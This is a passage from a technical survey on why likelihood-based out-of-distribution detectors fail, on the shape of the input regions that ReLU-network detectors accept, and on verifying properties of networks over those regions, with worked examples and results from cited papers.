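4. Reject a new batch if its average lies further from H than the cut-off.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of pairs of house-number images and all batches of ten, with about 1% false alarms. The test does worse when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have similar densities. For Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the average for CIFAR-10 images was closer to H than the average for held-out faces, so no cut-off could separate them. An autoregressive model trained on images of clothing had the same problem with images of letters, and the test rejected only 1% of batches of 25.

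Batch tests are also hard to use for screening a network's inputs, because the detector usually has to judge one input at a time. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) tested a single-image version that measures how far an image's log density is from the average. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, this method reached an AUROC of 0.845 on house numbers but only 0.458 on faces, where plain density reached 0.621.

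Choi and colleagues doubted that typicality was the whole explanation. If a flow fitted its data perfectly, it would map CIFAR-10 images to points about 55.4 from the centre of its Gaussian. Their models mapped photographs, house numbers and faces to shells with average distances between 42 and 54, so even images like the training data fell outside the typical set. They proposed a score, WAIC, that averages the log density over several separately trained models and subtracts the variance between them. WAIC separated house numbers from photographs perfectly. In a Gaussian example, however, it is highest at the centre, so it should not detect inputs with atypically high density.

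However, this result is weak evidence against typicality because Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce it in 2019. In their models, the WAIC scores of house numbers overlapped with or exceeded those of photographs.

*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar et al., 2021) extends the typicality test to several measurements. The method computes a few statistics of the model for each input, such as the separate terms of a variational autoencoder's bound. It fits a simple density to these statistics over the training data and rejects inputs with unusual values. It works for single inputs and can detect unusual combinations of individually ordinary values.

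Checking whether an input's statistics are typical can fail because very different inputs can have the same statistics. In the Gaussian example, the point with all 3,072 coordinates equal to 1 is exactly √3,072 from the centre, so its density is typical, but it looks nothing like a sample. Adding the average coordinate as a second statistic would detect this point, but not one with half its coordinates at 1 and half at −1.

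### Simple images and common backgrounds

Serrà and colleagues gave the more direct explanation that density models favour simple images. They averaged the pixels of random-noise images in larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour. The log density under a model trained on CIFAR-10 rose as the blocks grew.

To measure complexity, they compressed each image losslessly and recorded the file size L(x) in bits per dimension. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and log density across all their datasets was between −0.90 and −0.96. Scoring images by file size alone, with smaller files counted as more normal, gave an AUROC of 0.077 on house numbers, close to the 0.083 from Glow's density.

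Their repair adds the file size back:

s(x) = log₂ p(x) / d + L(x),

where d is the number of dimensions. Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 4.5 as a compressed file, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.6. The photograph scores 1.0 and the house number 0.2, so the order is now right. The table shows the AUROC before and after the correction for models trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes, and TinyImageNet consists of small ImageNet photographs.

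| Unfamiliar images | Glow, density | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, density | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |

The correction works well on house numbers, but much less well on photographs about as complex as the training data. Some of this is expected because CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet share some classes with CIFAR-10. The choice of compressor also matters. For a Glow model trained on clothing, the AUROC on handwritten digits was 0.997 with one compression format and 0.493 with another.

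Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) came to a similar idea from genetics in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained a model on 250-letter DNA fragments from ten known classes of bacteria and tested it on classes discovered later. Plain likelihood gave an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a fragment, which varies between bacteria but is a poor indicator of whether a fragment comes from a known class.

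They therefore treated each input as a background part and a meaningful part, and assumed that the two are independent. They trained a second model, p₀, on corrupted data, usually with 10% to 20% of the positions changed at random. The corruption destroys the meaningful patterns but leaves the general statistics mostly intact. The new score is the likelihood ratio

s(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x).

If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels in the likelihood ratio. Using the ratio raised the AUROC to 0.755 on the bacteria, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for a CIFAR-10 model tested on house numbers. The complexity correction is also a likelihood ratio, with the compressor serving as p₀, because a code of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^−L.

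Likelihood ratios also have problems. The developer has to choose the amount of corruption, and Ren and colleagues used other out-of-distribution data to choose it. Cancelling the background also removes evidence that a detector may need, since a failing sensor might change only the background. The ratio can also be high where the density is low. For example, if p is a Gaussian with mean 0 and p₀ is a Gaussian with mean 1, both with standard deviation 1, the log ratio is ½ − x, so the detector accepts every number below some threshold, however far it is from the data.

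Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, attribute the high density that flows give simple images to how flows work. A flow's layers predict some pixels from others, and they can do this well by relying on the similarity between neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring pixels are similar in almost all images, especially smooth ones, so a flow trained on photographs also gives house numbers a high density. Changing the layers so that they can't rely on close neighbours improves detection, as does training the flow on features from a pretrained classifier. However, a flow trained on those features can't separate inputs that the classifier fails to distinguish, such as the dogs that Li and colleagues' network did not distinguish from cats.

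### Entropy and very small errors

Would a perfect density model solve the problem? Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from an identity for the average log density that a model p gives to inputs from a distribution q:

average of log p(x) = −H(q) − KL(q ‖ p).

The entropy H(q) is low if the inputs are concentrated or simple. The KL divergence measures how badly p fits them. Unfamiliar inputs can therefore score higher than familiar ones if their entropy is low enough to make up for the poor fit.

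In Nalisnick and colleagues' 2018 figures, a Glow model trained on images of house numbers uses 2.057 bits per dimension to encode such images, which is a rough estimate of their entropy. A model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs uses 2.389 for the house numbers, so its poorer fit adds only about 0.332. The same model uses 3.464 for photographs, even though it was trained on them. The increase from poor fit would have to be more than four times as large for the house numbers to receive a likelihood as low as the photographs.

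In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) object to explanations that would apply even to a perfect model. CIFAR-10 contains no house numbers, so its true distribution should give them practically no density, and a model that gives them a high density is wrong.

This objection seems right, but the error can be extremely small. A model could be exact for photographs, except that it reserves a total probability of 10^−307 for house numbers and distributes it like the Glow model trained on house numbers. It would need 2.057 bits per dimension for a house number, plus 0.332 for the reserved probability, because 10^−307 is about 2^−1,020. The total is 2.389, the figure Nalisnick and colleagues measured. On the training data, this error would change the average log density by about 10^−307, and nobody would ever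 see the model generate a house number.

Estimation error and low entropy therefore both contribute to the problem. A model can give simple images an enormous density but almost no probability, and neither the training objective nor a test on held-out photographs penalises this noticeably. More data or longer training is therefore unlikely to remove the problem reliably.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, use geometry to explain how a model can assign high density to a region that has very little probability. Simple images lie near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the image space, and a thin region around such a surface has very little volume. For example, a region that is 0.1 wide in 1,000 directions and 1 wide in all others has a volume of 10^−1,000. If its probability is 10^−307, its average density is 10^693.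 Their detection method estimates the number of dimensions in which the model's distribution extends around an input, and rejects inputs with high density and few such dimensions. It can't detect unfamiliar inputs that match the training data in both density and number of dimensions.

More recent work has confirmed the failure but has not agreed on its cause. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still lists typicality, estimation error and low-level features as competing explanations, and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) proposes another fix, based on entropy. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) adds evidence that a better density model can be a worse detector, reporting that partially trained models mostly detect unfamiliar images better than fully trained ones.

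Researchers have also begun to look at more than the final likelihood. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that the earlier fixes all reduce the model's output to one number or a few. It uses a model built from many small distributions and compares the likelihoods at all of its nodes, although it judges batches rather than single inputs. *The Signal in the Noise* uses a flow to turn an image back into noise and tests whether the noise has the distribution it should. Such a test could expose the point with all coordinates equal to 1, even though its distance from the centre is ordinary.

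### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even knowing the exact density isn't enough to determine which inputs are anomalous. Density is probability per unit volume, and an invertible change of coordinates can stretch some regions and shrink others. This loses no information about the input, but it can change which points have the higher density.

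Take the brightness of a single pixel. Image files usually store brightness in a compressed form, and the actual light intensity is roughly the stored value raised to the power 2.2. Suppose the stored value x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so bright pixels are more common. To get the density of the intensity, we divide by the derivative of x^2.2:

2x / (2.2 x^1.2) ≈ 0.91 x^−0.2.

| Stored value | Density of stored value | Density of light intensity |
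|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.44 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.93 |

The order of the densities reverses between stored values and intensities. A detector that accepts the densest 75% of the data accepts stored values above 0.5 if it works with stored values, and stored values below 0.87 if it works with intensities. Both detectors use the exact density and have the same false alarm rate, but the first rejects dark pixels and the second rejects bright ones.

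These effects add up across a whole image. For one image with every value at 0.1 and another with every value at 0.9, converting to intensities changes the difference in log density by about 8,100 nats. The gap between photographs and house numbers in the 2018 experiment was about 2,300 nats.

One reply is that some coordinates are natural for a task. If an engineer cares about equal steps in a pendulum's angle and speed, it makes sense to measure volume in those units. This defence is reasonable for a control system with a few physical variables, but much weaker for images, where equal steps in pixel values have no such meaning.

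Another reply is to use a score that does not depend on the coordinates. A likelihood ratio p/p₀ has this property, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But the developer must then choose p₀, which amounts to saying what the anomalies are like. Typicality tests still depend on the coordinates, because some change of coordinates makes the density of a continuous distribution uniform over a box, and every point in the box is then typical.

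Even with the coordinates fixed, detection performance depends on the choice of anomalies. Li and colleagues give an example in which a Gaussian model with mean 0 matches the data exactly, but detection is best when the model's mean goes to minus infinity. Suppose the data follow a standard Gaussian and the anomalies follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The true density gives an AUROC of 0.855. Treating lower values as more normal gives 0.921, because the anomalies tend to lie on the right. If they lay on the left, the same rule would perform very badly. A density threshold is a compromise for a developer who doesn't know where the anomalies will be, and it also requires the developer to choose how to measure volume.

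### What the two kinds of threshold accept

A one-sided threshold on density accepts simple inputs of almost every kind. In Serrà and colleagues' results for Glow, the AUROC for separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs is 0.083, which implies that a threshold accepting 95% of the photographs also accepts at least 91% of the house numbers. For handwritten digits, the AUROC is 0.001, so the same threshold accepts at least 99.8% of them. People can also deliberately construct inputs that the threshold accepts. Choi and colleagues altered meaningless images to raise their likelihood under a model of handwritten digits, and practically all of them scored higher than real digits.

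A typicality test removes the plain images and many of the house numbers, but it does not make the accepted region small. For the Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, a one-sided threshold that accepts 95% of samples gives a ball of radius 56.6. A two-sided threshold that accepts the same share gives a shell between radii 54.0 and 56.8. The shell has roughly 190,000 times the volume of the ball, because it extends slightly further out and almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface.

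Many of the inputs that remain are easy to find. Glow gives a plain grey image far too high a density to pass a single-image typicality test, and random pixels far too low a density. Its log density changes continuously as one image fades into the other, so some image in between has exactly the log density of an average photograph and passes the test. That image is a nearly uniform grey square with faint noise. Encoding noise spread evenly over w brightness levels takes at least log₂ w bits per dimension on average under any model, so at the photographs' average of 3.464 bits, the noise can cover only about 11 of the 256 levels.

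## What shape does the accepted region have in input space?

In feature space, many detectors accept a region that is easy to describe. The Mahalanobis rule, for example, accepts an ellipsoid around each class mean. But a safety claim is about inputs, so it concerns the preimage of those ellipsoids, the set of all inputs whose features fall inside one of them. If a ReLU network computes the features, this preimage is a union of convex pieces with simple formulas. There may be a huge number of pieces, and some may extend to infinity.

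### Deriving one piece

A ReLU unit is either off, with output 0, or on, in which case it outputs its weighted sum unchanged. Once we fix which units are on, every layer up to the features is affine, so φ(x) = Wx + b for some matrix W and vector b. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, give explicit formulas for W and b and for the inputs to which they apply. We can use these to find one piece of the accepted region:

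1. Run an input through the network and record which units are on.
2. Multiply the layers' weight matrices together, with zeros in the rows of the units that are off, to get W. The constants combine in the same way to give b.
3. For each hidden unit, write the linear inequality that keeps it on or off. The inputs that satisfy all these inequalities form a linear region, a convex set with flat walls.
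4. Substitute Wx + b for the features in the detector's rule.

For the ellipsoid around a class mean μ, with covariance matrix V and threshold t = −r², the last step gives

(Wx + b − μ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (Wx + b − μ) ≤ r².

The inputs x that satisfy this quadratic inequality form a convex set. The piece is the part of this set inside the linear region's walls, so it is convex too. The accepted region A is the union of these pieces over all linear regions and classes. With the energy rule, the detector instead rejects a convex set in each linear region and accepts the rest.

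Most networks have fewer features than input dimensions. If a network turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image into 512 features, each linear region has at least 2,560 independent directions v with Wv = 0. Moving the input in such a direction within the region doesn't change the features. The quadratic set therefore extends to infinity in these directions, and only the region's boundaries or the limits on pixel values can bound it.

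### Example 1: an unbounded region

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes the features max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂). Its linear regions are the four quadrants of the plane. The detector accepts an input if its features lie within distance 1 of (2, 0).

| Linear region | Features | Accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | (x₁, x₂) | upper half of the disc of radius 1 around (2, 0) |
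| x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | (x₁, 0) | strip with x₁ between 1 and 3 |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0 | (0, x₂) | none |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | (0, 0) | none |

The accepted region is a half disc joined to a strip that extends downward without limit. The input (2, −1,000,000) has features (2, 0), so it gets the best possible score. Even if sensor values are limited to between −10 and 10, the strip makes up 93% of the accepted area.

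Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, prove that every connected part of a ReLU classifier's decision region is unbounded if the network is narrow, meaning that no layer is wider than the number of inputs. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness* (2020) gives a version for networks with a single output and at least two inputs, where the set selected by a threshold is always either empty or unbounded. This applies directly to a detector whose score is the output of a narrow ReLU network.

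Bounding a region in d dimensions takes at least d + 1 flat walls. In the plane, for example, two lines can't enclose an area, but three can form a triangle. A network with two inputs and three hidden units can therefore accept only a triangle.

The theorem doesn't apply to many networks because their layers are too wide. A controller with three inputs may have dozens of units per layer, and an image classifier's first layer often produces more numbers than the image contains. This width makes bounded regions possible but doesn't guarantee them. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) found that in the last layers of two image classifiers, linear regions containing training data were more often unbounded than linear regions in general. Gaines and Bi suggest that a classifier needs most of its complexity between the classes, which leaves many of the data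 points in the outer regions. In a network that predicts house prices, where the output has to fit the data points themselves, regions with data were less often unbounded.

### Example 2: a fragmented region

The tent map rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Two ReLU units can compute it:

T(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½).

Suppose a network applies T to its input k times, with two units per layer, and the detector accepts outputs of at least 0.9. For k = 1, the detector accepts inputs from 0.45 to 0.55. For k = 2, the first layer must output a value between 0.45 and 0.55, which happens for inputs from 0.225 to 0.275 and from 0.725 to 0.775. Each further layer doubles the number of intervals and halves their length.

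| Layers, k | ReLU units | Separate intervals | Length of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 20 | 512 | 0.0002 |

The accepted region always has a total length of 0.1, so its volume doesn't show how fragmented it is. If we test the ten-layer version on 1,000 random inputs between 0 and 1, the detector will accept about 100 of them. Those inputs can fall in at most about 100 of the 512 accepted intervals, so the test misses at least four-fifths of the intervals where the guarded network might fail.

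The accepted region breaks into far more pieces as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs, a network of 200 units can apply the ten-layer map to each input separately. If the detector requires all ten outputs to be at least 0.9, the accepted region consists of 512¹⁰, or about 10²⁷, separate boxes.

A network must also be wide enough to split its accepted region into separate pieces. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves that the decision regions of certain networks stay connected if no layer is wider than the input, and shows that one extra unit can be enough to disconnect them. The tent network has one more unit per layer than it has inputs.

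### How many pieces are there?

The number of linear regions limits the number of pieces. If a network has N hidden units, there are 2^N ways for them to be on or off, so it has at most 2^N linear regions. A network with one hidden layer of N units and n inputs has at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

regions, where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of N. Randomly chosen weights almost always reach this maximum.

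Deep networks can have far more. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, describe each layer as folding its input space, so that several parts of the space land on top of each other. Whatever the later layers compute on the folded space then appears in every one of those parts. The tent map is a simple fold. For n inputs and L hidden layers with n₁, …, n_L units, all at least as wide as the input, they prove that some choice of weights gives at least

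⌊n₁/n⌋ⁿ × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/n⌋ⁿ × [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, n)]

regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This number grows exponentially with depth.

Trained networks don't seem to come close to it. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, counted the regions along straight lines through the input space of networks that classify handwritten digits. The count was about equal to the number of units in the network before training, and it stayed within a small factor of that during training. They also added random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the weights of a network that computes a sawtooth function with exponentially many teeth, like the tent example. This removed most of the linear pieces. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that sufficiently small changes to the weights never reduce the number of regions, but the changes may have to be very small.

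A second paper by Hanin and Rolnick, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), bounds the average number of regions in a network with random weights. If the network has more units (N) than inputs (n), the bound for a given volume of input space is roughly (CN)ⁿ/n!, where C is a constant. The bound doesn't depend on depth. The proof assumes limits on the network's gradients that could fail during training, but in the paper's experiments the number of regions changed little as the network trained, even when it had to memorise random data.

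Gaines and Bi trained small networks with four inputs to sort points into three clusters, then listed every linear region to get exact counts. The table compares the average counts over five networks with the two formulas above.

| Hidden layers of 16 units | Regions in trained networks | Maximum with the same units in one layer | Number that some weights reach or exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 2,517 |
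| 2 | 42,243 | 41,449 | 644,352 |
| 3 | 223,000 | 213,053 | 165 million |
| 4 | 624,000 | 679,121 | 42 billion |

The trained networks have about as many regions as a one-layer network with the same number of units, and at four layers they have tens of thousands of times fewer than the architecture allows. So an accepted region as fragmented as the one in the tent example is unlikely to arise by accident. But these experiments used small networks, and a proof about a particular network can't rely on what is typical.

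Even the typical number of regions soon becomes too large to list them all. Gaines and Bi stopped their search of the house-price network, which has eight inputs and 128 units, after 8 million regions. A one-layer network of that size can have about 1.5 trillion regions.

For images, the results on typical networks hardly help. When a network has fewer hidden units than inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's bound is just 2^N per unit of volume, where N is the number of hidden units. A one-layer network with 784 inputs, 192 hidden units and random weights does have 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, regions. Depth matters little here. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017) found in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* that a deep network can have more regions than every one-layer network with the same number of units only if it has more units than inputs.

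A can be simple even if the network has many linear regions, because many of them contain no accepted inputs and pieces in neighbouring regions often join up, as the half disc and the strip do. Gaines and Bi prove that a region has at most 2n neighbours on average, however large the network is, although regions with training data tend to have more. If the network has few inputs, a program could start from a training example and follow the accepted region from one piece to the next. This would find only the part of A connected to that example, so the program would also have to search the other linear regions to rule out separate parts.

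### Different inputs with the same features

The strip in the first example exists because the network maps very different inputs to the same features. When this makes unfamiliar inputs look familiar, researchers call it feature collapse. Li and colleagues' network, which didn't separate dogs from cats, is one case.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how to construct such inputs. They built an image classifier that is invertible except for its last step. It turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains, uses the first 1,000 as the logits for the ImageNet classes, and ignores the rest. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, about the same as the standard network ResNet18.

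The researchers combined the logits from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network backwards on the combination. The resulting image looked like the second one but had exactly the logits of the first. This way, they could attach almost any content to any set of logits. Gradient descent produced nearly the same effect in ResNet152, an ordinary classifier.

This is a serious problem for detectors that use only the logits, such as those based on the energy score. If such a detector accepts the first image, it must also accept the combined one, whatever the combined image shows. A detector that uses an earlier layer may be able to tell the two apart, but every layer that loses information maps some different inputs to the same activations, and a detector that uses only that layer can't distinguish them.

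Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the architecture, because ReLU units and subsampling discard information, and partly to the training loss. The usual loss doesn't reward a classifier for using more of the image than it needs to separate the classes. In a simpler test, they trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 10, in 100 dimensions. It was 100% accurate, but they could still move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction.

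High accuracy doesn't rule out feature collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) shows two networks that perform equally well on a toy problem, although only one keeps the classes apart in feature space. Valentin proposes testing for collapse directly by withholding a section of the training data and checking that the network doesn't map it to the features of the data it was trained on. This can reveal a collapse, but passing the test provides little evidence about other kinds of input.

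Training a classifier to keep its answer under small perturbations can make it more likely to keep that answer when a perturbation changes what the image shows. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found this error more often in classifiers trained this way than in ordinary ones.

### High confidence far from all data

Hein and colleagues prove that ReLU classifiers become extremely confident far from the training data. As an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually enters one of the network's linear regions and stays there, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. From then on, every logit is a linear function of α. Unless two classes have identical weights in that region, for almost every x one logit's lead over the others grows without limit, and the softmax confidence in its class tends to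 1.

Suppose a classifier's two logits are 0.3α and 0.1α at position α along a ray. Its confidence in the first class is then 1/(1 + e^(−0.2α)), which is 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50. A detector that accepts confident predictions will therefore accept nearly everything far enough away. The energy score has much the same problem, because it grows without limit along every ray on which at least one logit rises.

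The Mahalanobis rule avoids this in many directions. The features also become linear in α, so their distance from the class means grows and the detector eventually rejects the input. The exception is a direction in which the features stop changing. In the first example, all inputs with two negative coordinates have the features (0, 0). If the accepted disc were centred on (0.5, 0) instead of (2, 0), it would contain (0, 0), and the detector would accept the whole quadrant. Mahalanobis++ brings back part of the problem, because a ray whose features keep growing can stay inside one of its unbounded cones.

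Pixel values are limited to a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. But classifiers can also be highly confident on meaningless inputs within that range. Hein and colleagues trained classifiers to be unsure about noise images, and found that changing each pixel of such an image by up to 0.3 could still produce a confident prediction. They got better results by searching during training for the change that raised confidence most, and penalising confidence on the changed image.

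In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each unit responds to the distance from a training example. Far from the data, all responses fade to zero and the confidence approaches 1/K for K classes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives a classifier an extra class that provably dominates the original ones far from the training data. Neither result covers unfamiliar inputs close to the data.

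### Features that preserve distance

Feature collapse would be impossible if inputs that are far apart always had features that are far apart. Suppose that for some L > 0 and all inputs x and y,

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≥ L ‖x − y‖.

Suppose that, for some L > 0, the distance between any two inputs' features is at least L times the distance between the inputs. Then the preimage of a feature set with diameter D has diameter at most D/L, because two inputs with features in the set have features at most D apart. The cat ellipse in the earlier Mahalanobis example is 11.2 units long. If L were 0.5, all inputs with features inside it would lie within 22.4 of each other, and the accepted region couldn't contain an infinite strip. In the first example no such L exists, because (2, 0) and (2, −1,000,000) have the same features.

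A residual block can satisfy the condition. It computes x + g(x), and if g shrinks all distances by at least a factor c < 1, then

‖x + g(x) − y − g(y)‖ ≥ ‖x − y‖ − ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≥ (1 − c) ‖x − y‖.

So L = 1 − c for one block. Such a block is also invertible, which makes the preimage of an ellipsoid a single connected piece.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth, because the constants of successive blocks multiply. Ten blocks with c = 0.5 give L ≈ 0.001, so a feature set of diameter 11.2 could have a preimage about 11,500 across. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no two CIFAR-10 images are more than 55.4 apart, so this bound doesn't rule out any image. The network may preserve distances much better than the bound guarantees, but showing this would need a separate proof.

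Most image classifiers don't satisfy the condition. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that no network with fewer outputs than inputs can be bi-Lipschitz, the distance-preserving property that *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* aims for. In a ReLU network, this is because some input directions within each linear region don't affect the features. The theorem applies to image classifiers because they reduce the size of the image as they process it. Developers also usually let g stretch distances because this works better in practice, but then the argument for a single block fails too. Such methods therefore have no guaranteed L.

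Smith and colleagues offer a weaker explanation for why these methods still help. Shrinking an image removes fine detail but can keep coarse structure. They show that under certain conditions a residual block preserves differences in coarse structure, and that these differences survive the shrinking. After two layers that each halve the resolution, a 32 by 32 image keeps only the detail that an 8 by 8 image could show, so two images that differ only in finer detail may get the same features. The conditions must also hold at every intermediate layer, which they could not prove.

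*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports experiments in which these constraints reduced feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. The constraints improved detection on simple tasks but made no significant difference on harder ones. Training the network to reconstruct its input from the features, another proposed remedy, did not prevent collapse.

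Pixel distance is a poor choice of distance to preserve, because it is large between a digit and a slightly shifted copy, and can be small between two different digits. Valentin therefore asks for features that preserve semantic distance, and *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) likewise refers to a meaningful distance between inputs. Nobody has a formula for such a distance between images, so nobody can prove that a network preserves it.

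The condition is much more useful for a control network with a few physical inputs. Its designer can add the raw inputs to the features, which guarantees L ≥ 1, so every bounded set of features has a bounded preimage. This also works for images in principle, but the detector would again have to estimate a density over thousands of pixels.

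## How hard is it to prove a property for every accepted input?

To settle the universal claim, that a guarded network behaves acceptably on every accepted input, a verifier (a program that proves or refutes properties of networks) has to answer one query:

Is there an x with s(x) ≥ t and F(x, f(x)) > 0?

If the verifier finds an accepted input x that violates the property, it returns x as a counterexample. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds for the whole accepted region, however many pieces the region has. The verifier may also run out of time, which leaves the question open.

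### Joining the detector and the guarded network

Verifiers usually take a single network, a box of inputs (a lower and an upper limit for each input number) and linear conditions on the outputs. The query involves two networks, so we combine them into one that takes x and outputs both s(x) and f(x). If the detector scores f's features, the two computations share the layers up to those features.

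F can also depend on the input x, as in the pendulum example. The combined network then needs a skip connection that copies x to the output. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest between verifiers. Several of its test problems make similar additions to a network. In one, a skip connection lets the verifier compare an aircraft taxiing controller with a linear approximation of it. Another adds layers to a network that predicts settings for a power grid, to compute how badly those settings violate the grid's constraints.

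The combined network can reduce the query to a single number, because a ReLU unit can compute the smaller of two values: min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b). The claim holds if the smaller of s(x) − t and F(x, f(x)) is below zero for every x in the box.

### Where the query doesn't fit standard tools

Many verification methods need linear conditions, but the Mahalanobis score is quadratic in the features. We can replace each ellipsoid of accepted features with a larger, flat-sided set, since a proof for the larger set also covers the ellipsoid. However, the larger set can extend far beyond the ellipsoid. If we rescale a 512-dimensional ellipsoid to a ball, the smallest cube around it has corners 22.6 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Some verifiers can instead bound squares directly. The best tool solved 68 of the 69 instances of the power-grid problem, which includes quadratic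 and trigonometric functions, though only for small changes to the input.

The energy score is easier to replace with linear conditions. It exceeds the largest of the K logits by at most log K, so every accepted input has at least one logit of t − log K or more. This gives one linear condition per logit, and the verifier can check the K conditions one at a time.

The accepted region may also extend to infinity, but methods based on bounds start from a finite box. For images, the range of pixel values supplies this box. For a controller, the engineer can use the range of each sensor as long as the system also rejects readings outside that range.

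The most serious problem is that the detector's condition applies to an output. In a typical verification task, the inputs lie in a small box around a test image, which greatly limits the values each layer can take. Here the box is the entire input range, and the condition s(x) ≥ t applies only at the end of the network. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) note in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* that the bounds a standard verifier gets from such a box are almost vacuous.

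### Solving the query by cases

Suppose a controller reads a number x between −1 and 1 and outputs f(x) = max(0, 2x). The detector's score is

s(x) = 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x),

which equals 1 − |x|. With t = 0.5, it accepts inputs from −0.5 to 0.5. Outputs of 1.2 or more are unacceptable. The largest output on an accepted input is 1, so the claim is true, but the verifier still has to prove it.

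The combined network has three ReLU units, with outputs a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x) and c = max(0, 2x). Once we fix which units are on, the whole query consists of linear inequalities, and standard algorithms can decide whether these have a solution. Each unit can be on or off, so there are eight cases.

The solver in *Reluplex* (2017) tries to avoid most of these cases. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear inequalities, and treats the input and output of each ReLU unit as separate variables that may temporarily disagree. On the example, it could proceed like this:

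1. Find values that satisfy the linear conditions, such as x = 0, a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1.2. The score is 1 and the output is 1.2, but c should be 0.
2. Try to repair the disagreement. Raising x to 0.6 makes c correct, but then a must be 0.6, and the score drops to 0.4.
3. If repairs keep failing, split on a unit. If the third unit is off, c is 0, which is an acceptable output. If it is on, 2x is at least 1.2, so x is at least 0.6 and the score is at most 0.4. Both cases are impossible, so there is no counterexample.

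One split was enough here. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), many units never need a split, which makes the method practical. But each further split can double the number of cases. The first large test of *Reluplex* was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units, and so about 10^90 possible on-off patterns. Reluplex's original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Reluplex's developers later built a successor called Marabou.

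### Bounding the network and splitting the rest

Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It computes limits for each unit from the limits of the units before it, and replaces the bend in each ReLU with straight lines. If a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. Such a unit is unstable, since it may be on or off. If l and u have the same sign, the unit is already linear on the box and needs no approximation.

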